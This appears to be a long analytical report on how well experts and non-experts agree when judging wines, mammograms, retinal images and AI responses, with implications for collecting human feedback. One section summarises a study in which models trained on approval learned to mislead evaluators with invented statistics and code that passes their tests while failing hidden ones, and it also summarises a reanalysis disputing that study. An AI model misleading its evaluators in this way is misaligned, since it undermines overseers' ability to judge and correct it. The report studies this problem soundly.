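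Experts and non-experts can also disagree about which of two things is better. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 blind ratings of 523 wines by 506 people, about 12% of whom had some wine training. Neither the tasters nor the servers knew the prices, which ranged from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. When one wine costs ten times as much as another, the paper's model predicts that people without training will rate the more expensive wine about four points lower on a 100-point scale, and that people with training will rate it about seven points higher.

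The evidence for a difference between the two groups is fairly strong (p = 0.015), but the evidence that the trained group preferred expensive wine is weaker (p = 0.095). Both effects are small, with price and training together explaining about 0.5% of the variation in ratings. Price isn't a reference standard for quality, so the result doesn't show that the trained tasters were right. They may have noticed something that others missed, or they may have acquired different tastes.

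Weil tried to separate these explanations in experiments that Goldstein and colleagues describe. Weil gave tasters triangle tests with wines from good and bad vintages, and with regular and reserve bottlings. They picked the odd one out 41% of the time for vintages and 40% for bottlings. About half of those who answered correctly preferred the supposedly better wine, and Goldstein and colleagues conclude that even people who can taste the difference are as likely to prefer the worse wine. But by the guessing formula, a score of 41% means only about one taster in nine detected a difference, and about seven in ten of the correct answers were lucky guesses. The even split therefore mostly reflects people who couldn't tell the wines apart, and is weak evidence about the preferences of those who could.

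### From tasting to judging AI responses

Tasting research gives some reason to expect that non-experts can compare AI responses well when the differences are easy to perceive, especially if a developer averages many judgments and asks about one quality at a time. It also suggests that practice on one kind of response may not help much with another. An evaluator who has learned to spot padding in travel advice might be no better than a beginner at spotting it in legal summaries. If trained beer tasters sort by colour without realising it, evaluators who say they judged accuracy may also have been influenced by layout without knowing it.

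The tasting analogy is less useful for factual errors. A taste difference is present in the sample, so everyone who drinks it has at least some chance of detecting it, and practice or more tasters can make a faint difference easier to detect. But the text of a response may contain no sign that a claim is false. An invented court case can have a plausible name, date and citation, and someone who doesn't know the relevant case law could reread the response many times without finding the error.

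Evaluators may see a difference between two responses and still not know which is better. The non-experts in the earlier dosing example could see that the two responses gave different doses, but not which dose was right. The olive oil study is a closer parallel to this than most tasting experiments, because consumers responded to the rancid flavour but did not treat it as a fault.

Subject knowledge may also carry over to new cases better than a trained palate does. A pharmacist who knows how the kidneys clear a drug can use that knowledge to check a response unlike any they have seen. The beer assessors' lasting advantage in matching new beers to descriptions is weak evidence of something similar, since that task depends partly on knowing what the words mean. However, none of these experiments tested whether people could recognise a false statement.

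## Why doctors agree on which case is worse but not on where to draw the line

Unlike drinks, medical images resemble AI responses in that a serious fault may be almost invisible. A biopsy or later scan often shows whether the doctor read the image correctly. Doctors also have to act on what they see, so each needs a threshold for calling a patient back or starting treatment.

### Two readers for each mammogram

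In England's breast screening programme, two readers usually examine each woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray), and each decides whether to recall her for more tests. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed the decisions of 192 readers on 401,682 women screened at 22 centres between 2012 and 2014. They left out cases in which the second reader knew the first reader's decision. The two readers agreed on 93.6% of women at a first screening and 97.2% at later ones.

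These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because readers recall so few women. Someone who recalled nobody would have agreed with the first reader 90% of the time at first screenings and 96% at later ones. Quinn and colleagues therefore also report three measures that correct for chance. All three use the kappa formula given earlier and differ only in p_e, the estimate of how much agreement is due to chance.

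Cohen's kappa defines chance agreement, p_e, as the agreement expected if two readers each recalled women at random, at their own usual rate. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) always sets p_e at 50%. Gwet's agreement coefficient uses p_e = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of women recalled. At first screenings, where q is about 9%, chance agreement is 83% by Cohen's method and 17% by Gwet's. At later screenings q falls below 4%, which raises Cohen's figure to 93% and lowers Gwet's to 7%.

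| Measure | First screening | Later screenings | Later, women with cancer | Later, women without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 93.6% | 97.2% | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| Gwet's coefficient | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| PABAK | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Cohen's kappa ranks the last two groups in the opposite order from the other measures. Readers recalled about half of the women with cancer and about 3% of those without, so chance agreement is about 50% in the first group and about 94% in the second. Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening and for comparing groups with different recall rates.

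That warning is fair, but the other measures have a weakness too. PABAK is twice the percentage agreement minus one, so it always rises and falls with the percentage, and both mostly reflect agreement about women whom hardly any reader would recall. It helps to look only at women whom at least one reader wanted to recall. Both readers wanted to recall 48% of these women at first screenings and 46% at later ones. Readers disagreed about fewer women per thousand at later screenings, perhaps because they had earlier mammograms to look at, but when one reader wanted to recall a woman, the other was no more likely to agree than at first screenings.

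The same count explains the kappa result for women with cancer. When at least one reader recalled a woman who turned out to have cancer, both did 83% of the time, compared with 41% for women without a cancer diagnosis. About 95% of disputes concerned women without a diagnosis, so readers mostly disagreed about false alarms. Developers who ask evaluators to flag rare harmful responses can expect the same statistical problem, and it would help to publish the raw counts.

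Some of the disagreement comes from readers using different cut points. Quinn and colleagues classed readers by how often they recalled women, with "low" meaning 6% or less at first screenings and "high" meaning 10% or more. Percentage agreement was lowest when both readers had high recall rates, and Quinn and colleagues infer that such readers recall different additional women. If readers differed only in their cut points, two high-recall readers should mostly recall the same women. The result therefore suggests that readers also differ in what catches their attention, although frequent recalls leave more room for disagreement in any case.

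The study does not show whether experience or reading volume makes a reader more accurate. Every reader in the original trial had to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and Quinn and colleagues did not compare readers by years of practice, though English guidelines recommend pairing inexperienced readers with experienced ones. Research on an eye disease compares experts with non-experts more directly and isolates the cut point more clearly.

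### Where eye specialists draw the line

Retinopathy of prematurity is a disease of the blood vessels in the retina in babies born early. Most cases resolve on their own, but some lead to blindness. Doctors decide which babies to treat partly by looking for "plus disease", in which the vessels at the back of the eye are wider and more twisted than in a standard photograph. A middle category, "pre-plus", covers vessels that are abnormal but not enough to count as plus disease.

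In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016) asked eight experts to sort two sets of photographs into these categories. Each had more than ten years of clinical experience with the disease and more than five publications on it. The reference standard combined three independent readings of each image with the result of the baby's eye examination.

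The experts agreed poorly, with a mean weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.30 and individual values from 0 to 0.75. They matched the reference standard on 80% to 94% of images in a set of 100, but on only 29% to 79% in a set of 34. *Computer-based image analysis promising for ROP* (Ophthalmology Times, 2017), a report of a talk by Campbell, adds that one expert found plus disease in 6 of the 100 images and another in 29.

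Campbell and colleagues then ordered the images by severity, using the experts' average classification. Each expert was consistently strict or lenient across the images, as if using their own cut points for pre-plus and plus disease.

Differences of this kind can sharply reduce agreement on labels without affecting agreement on severity. Suppose nine images run from 1 (mildest) to 9 (most severe), and two doctors perceive them identically. One doctor calls images 4 to 6 pre-plus and 7 to 9 plus, while the other calls 7 and 8 pre-plus and only 9 plus. They give the same label to four images, and their weighted kappa is 0.40 if labels one category apart count as half an agreement. Yet they would agree on which image was worse in all 36 possible pairs.

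A statistical model with one term for the image and one for the expert's general severity accounted for only part of the variation in the real experts' scores: 82% in one set of images and 66% in the other. The rest could come from random inconsistency, or from experts noticing or valuing different things.

*Evaluation of a novel retinopathy of prematurity severity scale* (Campbell, Kim and colleagues) reviews several reasons why experts' diagnoses differ. A diagnosis of "plus disease" in effect means "this baby needs treatment", so a doctor's willingness to treat can affect the diagnosis. Doctors in different regions also diagnose differently, which may reflect their training. Doctors are more likely to see plus disease in babies whose background puts them at higher risk. When experts who disagree explain their reasoning, they often point to different features of the image, which suggests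 that they weigh the features differently as well as drawing the line in different places.

The Ophthalmologist's *ROP Variability Across Norway* (2026) reports that Austeng and colleagues asked all 15 doctors in Norway who make their own treatment decisions for retinopathy of prematurity to grade 180 images. Agreement was high for clearly normal eyes and clear plus disease, and lower near the boundaries between categories. Different cut points would produce this pattern, but so would random error. On average, the Norwegian doctors gave fewer pre-plus or plus grades than there were in the American reference standard.

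Doctors in one region of Norway have treated unusually many babies, but in a test, doctors at that region's centre tended to diagnose plus disease less often than the Norwegian reference standard. This makes a low cut point a less likely explanation for the number of treatments than it first seemed. It does not entirely rule it out, because the doctors knew about the regional differences before the test and may have graded more cautiously than usual.

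### Asking which eye is worse

*Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper with the same main title, tested whether comparing images would reveal agreement that sorting them into categories had hidden. Six experts and five other graders did both tasks, and in each comparison they judged which of two images showed worse disease. The researchers turned each person's comparisons into a ranking with the Elo method, which was designed for rating chess players. An image gains points whenever the grader calls it the worse of a pair, and gains more if the other image had the higher score.

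On the set of 34 images, the experts' mean weighted kappa for categories was 0.27, while their rankings had a mean correlation of 0.84. On the larger set, expert and non-expert rankings correlated at 0.95 to 0.98. These results are some of the best evidence that people can disagree about labels while largely agreeing about order.

The improvement from 0.27 to 0.84 overstates the benefit of comparing because the two figures are different statistics. Campbell, Kim and colleagues had five graders score 499 images from 1 to 9, without comparing images, and calculated both statistics from the same scores. The mean weighted kappa was 0.67 and the mean correlation was 0.88. A correlation is unaffected by a constant difference in severity between two graders, so switching from kappa to correlation removes some of the measured disagreement even when the task stays the same.

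A ranking also combines many judgments by the same person, so if a grader makes a mistake on one pair, their other comparisons can largely correct it, which isn't possible with a single label. Developers who collect one choice per pair of AI responses should therefore expect less agreement on each choice than these correlations suggest. Sorting into categories also worked well when the researchers averaged the results, giving a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the one from comparisons. Averaging across experts with different cut points produces a finer scale than any one of them uses, because an image that all six call plus disease will rank above one that only three do.

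The images probably also contributed to the near-perfect correlations on the larger set. If these were the same 100 images that Campbell and colleagues used, most were fairly easy to classify, and obvious differences may have raised the correlations, as with Moskowitz's 37 sauces.

The five non-experts in this study all worked as image graders, and three were physicians. Some probably had considerable practice, since the one non-physician among Campbell, Kim and colleagues' graders was a study coordinator experienced in reviewing these images. The result shows that people can rank images well without an expert's clinical record and publications, but a crowd worker seeing a retina for the first time might do much worse.

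A study of less experienced graders suggests that they would. *Telemedical diagnosis of retinopathy of prematurity* compared three experts with 14 residents (doctors in specialist training) and students, who had two hours of instruction. They graded photographs from 248 eye examinations, and the study checked their grades against an experienced ophthalmologist's direct examination. The experts caught 95% of eyes with more serious disease and correctly cleared 93% of the others. Residents caught 87% but cleared only 73%, while students caught 73% and cleared 91%.

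Residents and students differed mostly in where they drew the line. Under the standard model behind the tasting tests, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.7 for residents, 2.0 for students and 3.1 for experts. The model predicts that if each group had instead compared one diseased eye with one healthy eye, residents would have picked the diseased eye 89% of the time, students 92% and experts 99%. These are rough estimates from group averages, but they imply that comparison would remove most of the difference between residents and students and leave experts clearly ahead of both.

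Later research with more experts is harder to interpret. In *Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022), 34 members of the committee behind the disease's international classification labelled 30 photographs for plus disease and compared the photographs with one another. The paper gives a mean weighted kappa of 0.67 and a mean correlation of 0.88, the same figures as for Campbell, Kim and colleagues' five graders, who scored a different set of images. The match could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to rely on the 2022 figures. The paper also reports that the members' labels varied significantly, and that a computer's severity score correlated at 0.90 with their average classification.

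### Lawyers comparing AI documents

If comparison helps experts judge eyes, it may also help them judge AI output. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, and 30 realistic tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or revising a clause in a client's favour. For each task, the researchers had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels of quality by instructing it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance.

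On some tasks, a lawyer graded one document from each level against a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. On others, the lawyer compared the three documents in pairs. Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task and measured how closely they matched the intended order. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match and random ordering would average 0. Comparisons were also quicker, with a median of 1.9 minutes versus 4.7 for rubric grading.

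Individual judgments differed much less. A lawyer comparing two documents chose the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, and that document received the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time. Pooling judgments magnifies this difference. The study collected an average of 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If lawyers' errors were independent, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time at 66.9% individual accuracy, but only about 64% of the time at 54.2%.

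The intended order is also a weak reference standard. An "excellent" document is one that the model wrote when told to be excellent, and it might be worse than its "good" counterpart. One lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged that the method produced realistic differences, but nobody independently established which document in each pair was better. Yang and colleagues kept the differences modest because more obvious ones could have made the comparisons trivial.

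The better documents were also usually longer. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues rewrote the lower-quality documents to reverse which document in each pair was longer, then brought lawyers back for 300 comparisons. The researchers estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better document, assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. Without that part, lawyers would have chosen the better document only about 56% of the time. This is close to the figure for rubrics, although length may have raised rubric scores too. Lawyers may have been right to favour longer documents, because a thorough legal analysis often needs more space.

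The result is weaker evidence about cut points than it first appears. Each lawyer who used a rubric on a task scored all three documents, so a strict lawyer would have lowered all three scores and left their order unchanged. The rubrics are a more likely explanation. When two documents were compared on a single criterion, they received the same score about three-quarters of the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may not have measured the qualities the study varied. Lawyers may also have recognised good work that the criteria did not describe, or found it easier to compare two documents than to score one.

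Comparison had an advantage at every level of experience, though the advantage was smallest among the most senior lawyers. Since all the participants were lawyers, the study does not show whether non-experts could have chosen as well as they did.

### What comparison leaves in place

An evaluator who misses a fault when grading a response may miss it again in a comparison. In the English screening data, neither reader recalled 2,925 of the 6,856 women who turned out to have cancer. Many of these cancers were found only at the next screening, about three years later, and may have been invisible or absent at the earlier one. But if both readers overlooked a small tumour, comparing that mammogram with a healthy one would help only if it drew their attention to the tumour. JudgmentBench did not test for an equivalent fault, such as citing a case that does not exist, because its three levels differed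 in qualities such as depth and nuance.

Comparing cases also doesn't remove disagreement about how much each criterion matters. If one eye specialist looks mainly at how wide the vessels are and another at how twisted they are, they will disagree about some pairs however carefully they compare them. Specialists may find it unusually easy to agree when comparing retinal images, because the two features often worsen together, whereas one AI response can be more fluent than another without being more accurate.

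Comparing two cases also doesn't show where to draw the line. A doctor who knows that one baby's eyes are worse than another's still has to decide whether either baby needs treatment, and a developer who knows which of two responses is safer still has to decide whether that response is safe enough to show a user.

Eye specialists can now grade an image by comparing it with a fixed set of reference photographs. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2024) describes a study in which 30 specialists graded 150 images twice, once with the usual three categories and once by picking the closest of nine reference photographs. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, was modestly higher with the photographs (0.75) than with the categories (0.67). According to *P score*, the paper that introduced the photographs, the international classification now includes them, but they do not yet replace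 the diagnosis of plus disease in treatment decisions. Developers could give evaluators a series of reference responses, from harmless to dangerous, and ask which one a new response most resembles. Someone would still have to decide which reference response marks the limit of what the chatbot may say.

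## When non-experts choose the same AI response as experts

Researchers who run three public voting sites have tested whether non-experts choose the same AI responses as experts. They asked experts to judge pairs of responses that users had already voted on.

### Who counted as an expert

On Chatbot Arena, the experts were two graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley. Chiang and colleagues asked them to check the facts in each response with tools such as a search engine, which took three to five minutes per pair. Each pair compared GPT-4-Turbo with a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, and all three models are now well out of date.

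In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) did the same for requests that include an image, such as reading a diagram or explaining a cartoon. Their experts were PhD students, who gave their own preferences. Three of them judged 100 of the pairs, so the experts' choices can also be compared with each other.

*BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin et al., 2025) describes a site where users compare AI-written programs and can run them before voting. Two programmers, each with more than five years' experience in the relevant languages, re-judged 470 of these comparisons. They had to run every program, try it out and decide within ten minutes.

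Only the programmers were experts in the subject of the requests. Chatbot Arena's requests ranged from poetry to mathematics and medicine, and no two people could be specialists in all of those subjects. The graduate students differed from ordinary users mainly in taking more care and looking things up.

| Site and comparison | Users with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 73% and 78% | 90% |
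| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% |
| VisionArena, without ties | 72% | 77% |
| VisionArena, with ties | 56% | 59% |
| BigCodeArena | 80% and 86% | 83% |

The last column is the benchmark for users, because even a user who judged as well as the experts would disagree with them about as often as they disagree with one another. Users on BigCodeArena met this benchmark, matching the two programmers 83% of the time on average. On VisionArena, they fell five points short when ties were excluded, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 100 pairs. On Chatbot Arena, the average shortfall was one point for pairs with GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 15 points for pairs with Llama-2-13B.

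Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. In the earlier model, this is a lack of sensitivity, not a difference in weights. Chiang and colleagues attribute most disagreement between experts to requests with no single right answer.

### Why these figures may overstate agreement

Much of the agreement on Chatbot Arena may come from the large difference in quality between the models. The experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 89% and 87% of the time, and users preferred it 81% of the time. If users and the first expert had chosen GPT-4-Turbo at those rates but had nothing else in common, they would still have agreed on

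0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 75% of pairs.

They actually agreed on 73%. For the second expert, the same calculation gives 73%, and the actual figure was 78%. Agreement was more impressive for the pairs with GPT-3.5-Turbo, where users matched the experts about 7 and 12 points more often than the calculation predicts. (It assumes that neither the preference rates nor the agreement rates include ties.)

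Nobody knew which model had written which response, so users needed some discernment to choose the stronger model so often. But the Llama figures give little sign that users and experts agreed on when the weaker model had written the better response. Such cases matter more now that the leading models are closely matched. By the earlier estimate, the top model on Arena's leaderboard wins only about 54% of its decisive votes against the tenth-ranked model.

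Leaving out ties also raises agreement. When Chou and colleagues included them, agreement between users and experts fell by 16 points. Some of that fall is inevitable, because a third option gives evaluators more ways to disagree. But a tie is often the right answer when two responses are equally good, and excluding ties removes many of the closest pairs.

Users of these sites also write their own requests, so they know what they wanted and probably tend to ask about things they understand or can test. A crowd worker who judges a stranger's request has neither advantage. Chiang and colleagues expect their users to be mainly AI hobbyists and researchers, and Chou and colleagues think most of theirs work in science and technology, so the users are not a cross-section of the public.

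Some BigCodeArena users were experienced programmers. Zhuo and colleagues recruited 15 volunteers to use the site and vote, and 12 of them had at least three years' experience with Python. The volunteers had to continue each conversation for at least two exchanges, the minimum for a vote to enter the main dataset. They may therefore have cast a substantial share of the votes, in which case part of the 83% agreement is between programmers.

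Experts who are not specialists may miss the same errors as users, and their shared mistakes then count as agreement. Fact-checking made this less likely on Chatbot Arena, but Chou and colleagues do not describe a similar step.

### What running the code adds

Of the three sites, BigCodeArena has the best results for users, and being able to run the programs probably helped. Zhuo and colleagues give the example of two programs for a picture gallery website. Both look reasonable, and it is hard to tell which is better by reading the code. When a user runs them, one produces an attractive, working grid of pictures and the other does not. Someone who has never written a program can see that difference. In terms of the earlier formula, running the code lets non-experts notice a difference in accuracy that they would otherwise have missed.

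Users can also test whether a program does what they asked. One user who had requested an event-planning app entered a made-up event in its form to see whether it worked. They then complained that the design was boring, asked for brighter colours, and tried the new version with a more detailed event.

In 72% of the sessions in which the site recorded clicks and typing, the user tried the program for 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to find a button that doesn't work, but probably not to discover that the program stores passwords insecurely or fails on large files. An experienced programmer might find such faults by reading the code.

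Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 AI models to predict users' votes, first from the code alone and then with its output and screenshots as well. Thirteen of the models did better with the extra material. GPT-4o, for example, improved from 54.6% to 63.8%. The gains were largest for diagrams and games, where much of the quality is visible on the screen. These results are the closest evidence of how people would have voted without running the programs, which the study did not test.

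This only indirectly supports running code, because the users had seen the results before voting. A judge who sees what the voters saw should predict their votes better, whether or not the votes are right.

### Easy and hard cases

None of these studies reports agreement separately for easy and hard pairs. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) does so for a different task, classifying political texts. Evaluators read a passage and answered a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether a United Nations speech presents climate change as a security issue.

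Five specialists with doctorates in political science each labelled 20 texts in their own field. Two labelled the climate speeches and three labelled World Bank loan conditions. For each topic, the researchers used labels from ten AI models to choose the ten texts on which the models agreed most ("easy" in the table) and the ten on which they agreed least ("hard"). The "attentive non-experts" are the paper's three authors, doctoral students who are trained in political science but don't specialise in these topics.

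| Agreement | Easy texts | Hard texts |
|---|---|---|
| Among specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Among attentive non-experts | 93% | 60% |
| Between specialists and attentive non-experts | 90% | 56% |
| Among crowd workers | 60% | 66% |
| Between specialists and crowd workers | 68% | 66% |

On the easy texts, attentive non-experts gave nearly the same answers as specialists. On the hard texts, specialists disagreed with one another almost as often as they disagreed with non-experts, so specialist knowledge did not settle these cases. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 easy and 20 hard texts across the two topics, but the drop in agreement from 93% to 60% is too large to dismiss.

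Crowd workers did much worse than the other groups on easy texts. On hard texts they were no worse, and they matched the specialists slightly more often than the specialists matched one another, though the difference could be chance. A developer who tested evaluators only on hard cases might conclude that crowd workers are as good as specialists, when the figures are similar because everyone, including the specialists, often disagrees on those cases.

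The doctoral students had no specialist knowledge, so it cannot explain why they did so much better than crowd workers on easy texts. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that crowd workers have less incentive to pay attention. This is plausible, but the students had other advantages. They had written the instructions that everyone followed, and their general training in political science may have helped.

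The study's other evidence on attention is weak. Across all 14 classification tasks, crowd workers who took longer over the survey did not agree more often with the students. Education, political knowledge and following the news did not reliably predict agreement either, once the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. Total time is a crude measure of attention, and with 165 workers spread over 15 versions of the survey, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

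Clearer instructions increased agreement among the students and among the crowd workers. For one task, the researchers rewrote the rules to say more exactly what to include and exclude and how to handle mixed cases. Among the students, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement between the crowd workers and the students rose from 60% to 66%, but this increase could be due to chance.

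These results may not transfer fully to comparisons of AI responses. Evaluators may disagree on hard texts partly because they set different thresholds for how strongly a speech must refer to security. Those thresholds would not matter if they were comparing two speeches. In pairwise comparisons, the hard cases are more likely to be pairs of responses that are almost equally good.

### Crowd workers at six cents a judgment

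Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, paid 420 crowd workers to compare answers to search queries. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system looks up documents and writes an answer that cites them. The study used 1,352 pairs of answers of about 250 words, some written by people and some by GPT-4o. Five workers compared each pair on seven questions, such as which answer covers more aspects of the topic, which is easier to follow and which is better overall. Each worker's answer to one question cost about 6 cents.

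The workers' raw agreement was poor, with an average alpha of 0.19. They agreed most on how broadly and deeply an answer covered the topic (0.28 for both) and least on how consistent its writing style was (0.11). Gienapp and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate each worker's competence and removed roughly the lowest quarter, which raised the average to 0.41. It rose to 0.48 when the researchers set aside another 290 pairs, for which most of the seven questions had produced no majority.

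The method automatically produces some of this improvement. The model estimates workers' competence largely from how well they agree with one another, so it could exclude someone like the pharmacist in the earlier dosing example, who was right when everyone else was wrong. Removing pairs without a majority also removes disagreement by definition. The 0.48 figure is therefore better evidence that the remaining workers were consistent than that they were correct.

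The responses in the 290 pairs seem to have been hard to choose between. Three of the researchers judged 30 of the pairs and agreed little more than chance would predict, with an average alpha of 0.03. They chose the neutral option more often than the crowd workers, who tended to pick a winner anyway. For pairs like these, replacing crowd workers with the researchers would have raised the cost without producing a clear answer. The researchers were not specialists in each topic, though, so a specialist might have found differences they missed.

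Comparing answers also worked better than grading them. In a smaller test, workers rated 47 answers one at a time on four-point scales. After the same correction for competence, their alpha was 0.21, about half the 0.41 for comparisons. JudgmentBench found a similar advantage for comparisons when lawyers did the judging, so it does not seem to depend on expertise.

Gienapp and colleagues did not ask the workers to judge factual correctness or consistency with the cited documents, because that would have required closely comparing each answer with its sources. Workers took an average of 25 minutes for 15 pairs, or less than two minutes per pair, while Chatbot Arena's fact-checkers needed three to five. The study supports using crowd workers to judge qualities that a reader can see in the answer itself, such as coverage, but it provides no evidence that they would notice a false claim.

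### Conditions that favour agreement

Non-experts are most likely to choose the same response as experts when one response is visibly better or when they can check the result themselves. For example, they can compare two budgeting apps by entering a few expenses and seeing which app adds them up correctly. They have no such test for two explanations of a tax rule, and the wrong explanation may look just like the right one.

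Non-experts also need to be familiar with the criteria or have instructions that explain them clearly. Most people know what it means for an app to be easy to use, but they may be unsure what makes a summary "internally consistent", and will disagree partly because they interpret the term differently.

Evaluators also have to pay attention, even when the answer is easy to find. Users of a voting site have some reason to pay attention if they want the program they asked for. Crowd workers who earn the same for a hasty answer as for a careful one have less reason, so developers cannot assume that paid crowd workers will agree with experts just because users do.

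## When non-experts choose differently: missed faults and different standards

Non-experts sometimes prefer a response that experts reject. They may have missed its fault, or they may have noticed it and cared more about something else. Under the earlier formula, both explanations can produce the same choices. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to collect more than choices, for example by asking evaluators to look for a particular fault or explain what they liked.

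### Errors that crowd workers let through

In an early experiment for *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted faults in answers to 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer, varying in length (about 50 or 100 words), factual accuracy and quality of English. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

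A group of 377 crowd workers compared every pair of versions, and 20 experts compared a sample of 200 pairs. An expert here was someone with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not a specialist in the topic. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings. The table shows the win rates that these ratings imply, counting a tie as half a win.

| How often the correct answer wins | Crowd workers | Experts |
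|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer against long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short correct answer against short answer with major errors | 55% | 76% |
| Short correct answer against long answer with major errors | 42% | 69% |

The last row could mean that crowd workers noticed the errors but valued length more. Wu and Aji also asked about accuracy alone, which helps test this explanation. On accuracy, crowd workers rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with several major errors 955, which implies that the correct answer would win only 51% of the time. Workers who had noticed the errors would have had every reason to report them here, so the workers must mostly have missed them.

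The workers probably missed these errors more through inattention than ignorance, since doubting Floga takes no special knowledge. They also took little notice of bad grammar, which is visible on the page. When asked about language, they would have preferred a correct long answer to one in the style of an intermediate learner of English only 56% of the time. The website made them wait at least 20 seconds before answering, whereas the experts spent about two minutes on each pair. The experts' advantage may therefore come more from time and care than from their degrees. The experts also missed some errors, and their figures are rough because some versions appeared in only 28 of their comparisons.

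Evaluators can also miss errors and still choose the right response. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert judged 70 pairs of answers about drug treatment, each pair containing one answer by a physician and one by ChatGPT. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. Yet the beginner found false information in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.94 for their choices and 0.49 for the errors they found.

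The study had only one evaluator at each level of expertise, so it cannot show how expertise affects the ability to find errors. The beginner reported more errors than the advanced evaluator did. But the study does show that an evaluator could miss several of the chatbot's errors and still choose correctly, because the physicians' answers were so much better. If both answers had come from a chatbot, a single missed error might have decided the result.

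### Training models on approval

Training a model on evaluators' choices may also make its errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small language models with rewards meant to imitate human approval. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

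Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were correct. Wen and colleagues then looked at questions the model got wrong both before and after training. When the reward came from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, evaluators accepted 47% of the wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards. For programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so this rise was not due to less effort.

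The trained models had become better at appearing correct. They invented more persuasive statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to follow, so the students relied on simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set for that problem. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

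A later reanalysis casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the code cut the passages so short that about 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model being trained therefore often had no way to find the right answer. The reward model was given no passage at all, so it could not identify right answers and could only reward persuasive arguments.

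Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw any sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of correctness. The problem also did not return when they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, so the missing text was probably not the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on human approval can in principle reward misleading answers.

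Wen and colleagues replied that they left out the information deliberately, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. That is true of some evaluators, although the original paper did not mention it. A reward model that has never seen the passage lacks the information needed to check an answer, much like a non-expert who doesn't know the right dose of a medicine. The experiment is therefore more useful for illustrating what could happen when evaluators cannot check the facts than as evidence about training in general. We don't know whether experts would have resisted the trained models better, since all the evaluators were experienced at the task and the study did not compare levels of expertise.

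Other research suggests that appearances can mislead experts too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* examined what 46 physicians did when an AI model disagreed with them.

A 2026 paper reports that physicians who had answered correctly on their own kept their answer 92% of the time when the AI's wrong advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. If the questions with citations also differed in other ways, citations explain only part of the drop. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a small qualitative study, similarly found that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the material became denser, and so accepted well-written answers that were wrong.

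### Comfort and agreement in emotional support

A response can have a serious fault without a factual error or an invented source. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied responses to people in distress and distinguished three things such a response may do: soothe the user, reframe the situation by suggesting another way to see it, or endorse the user's view of what happened and who is to blame.

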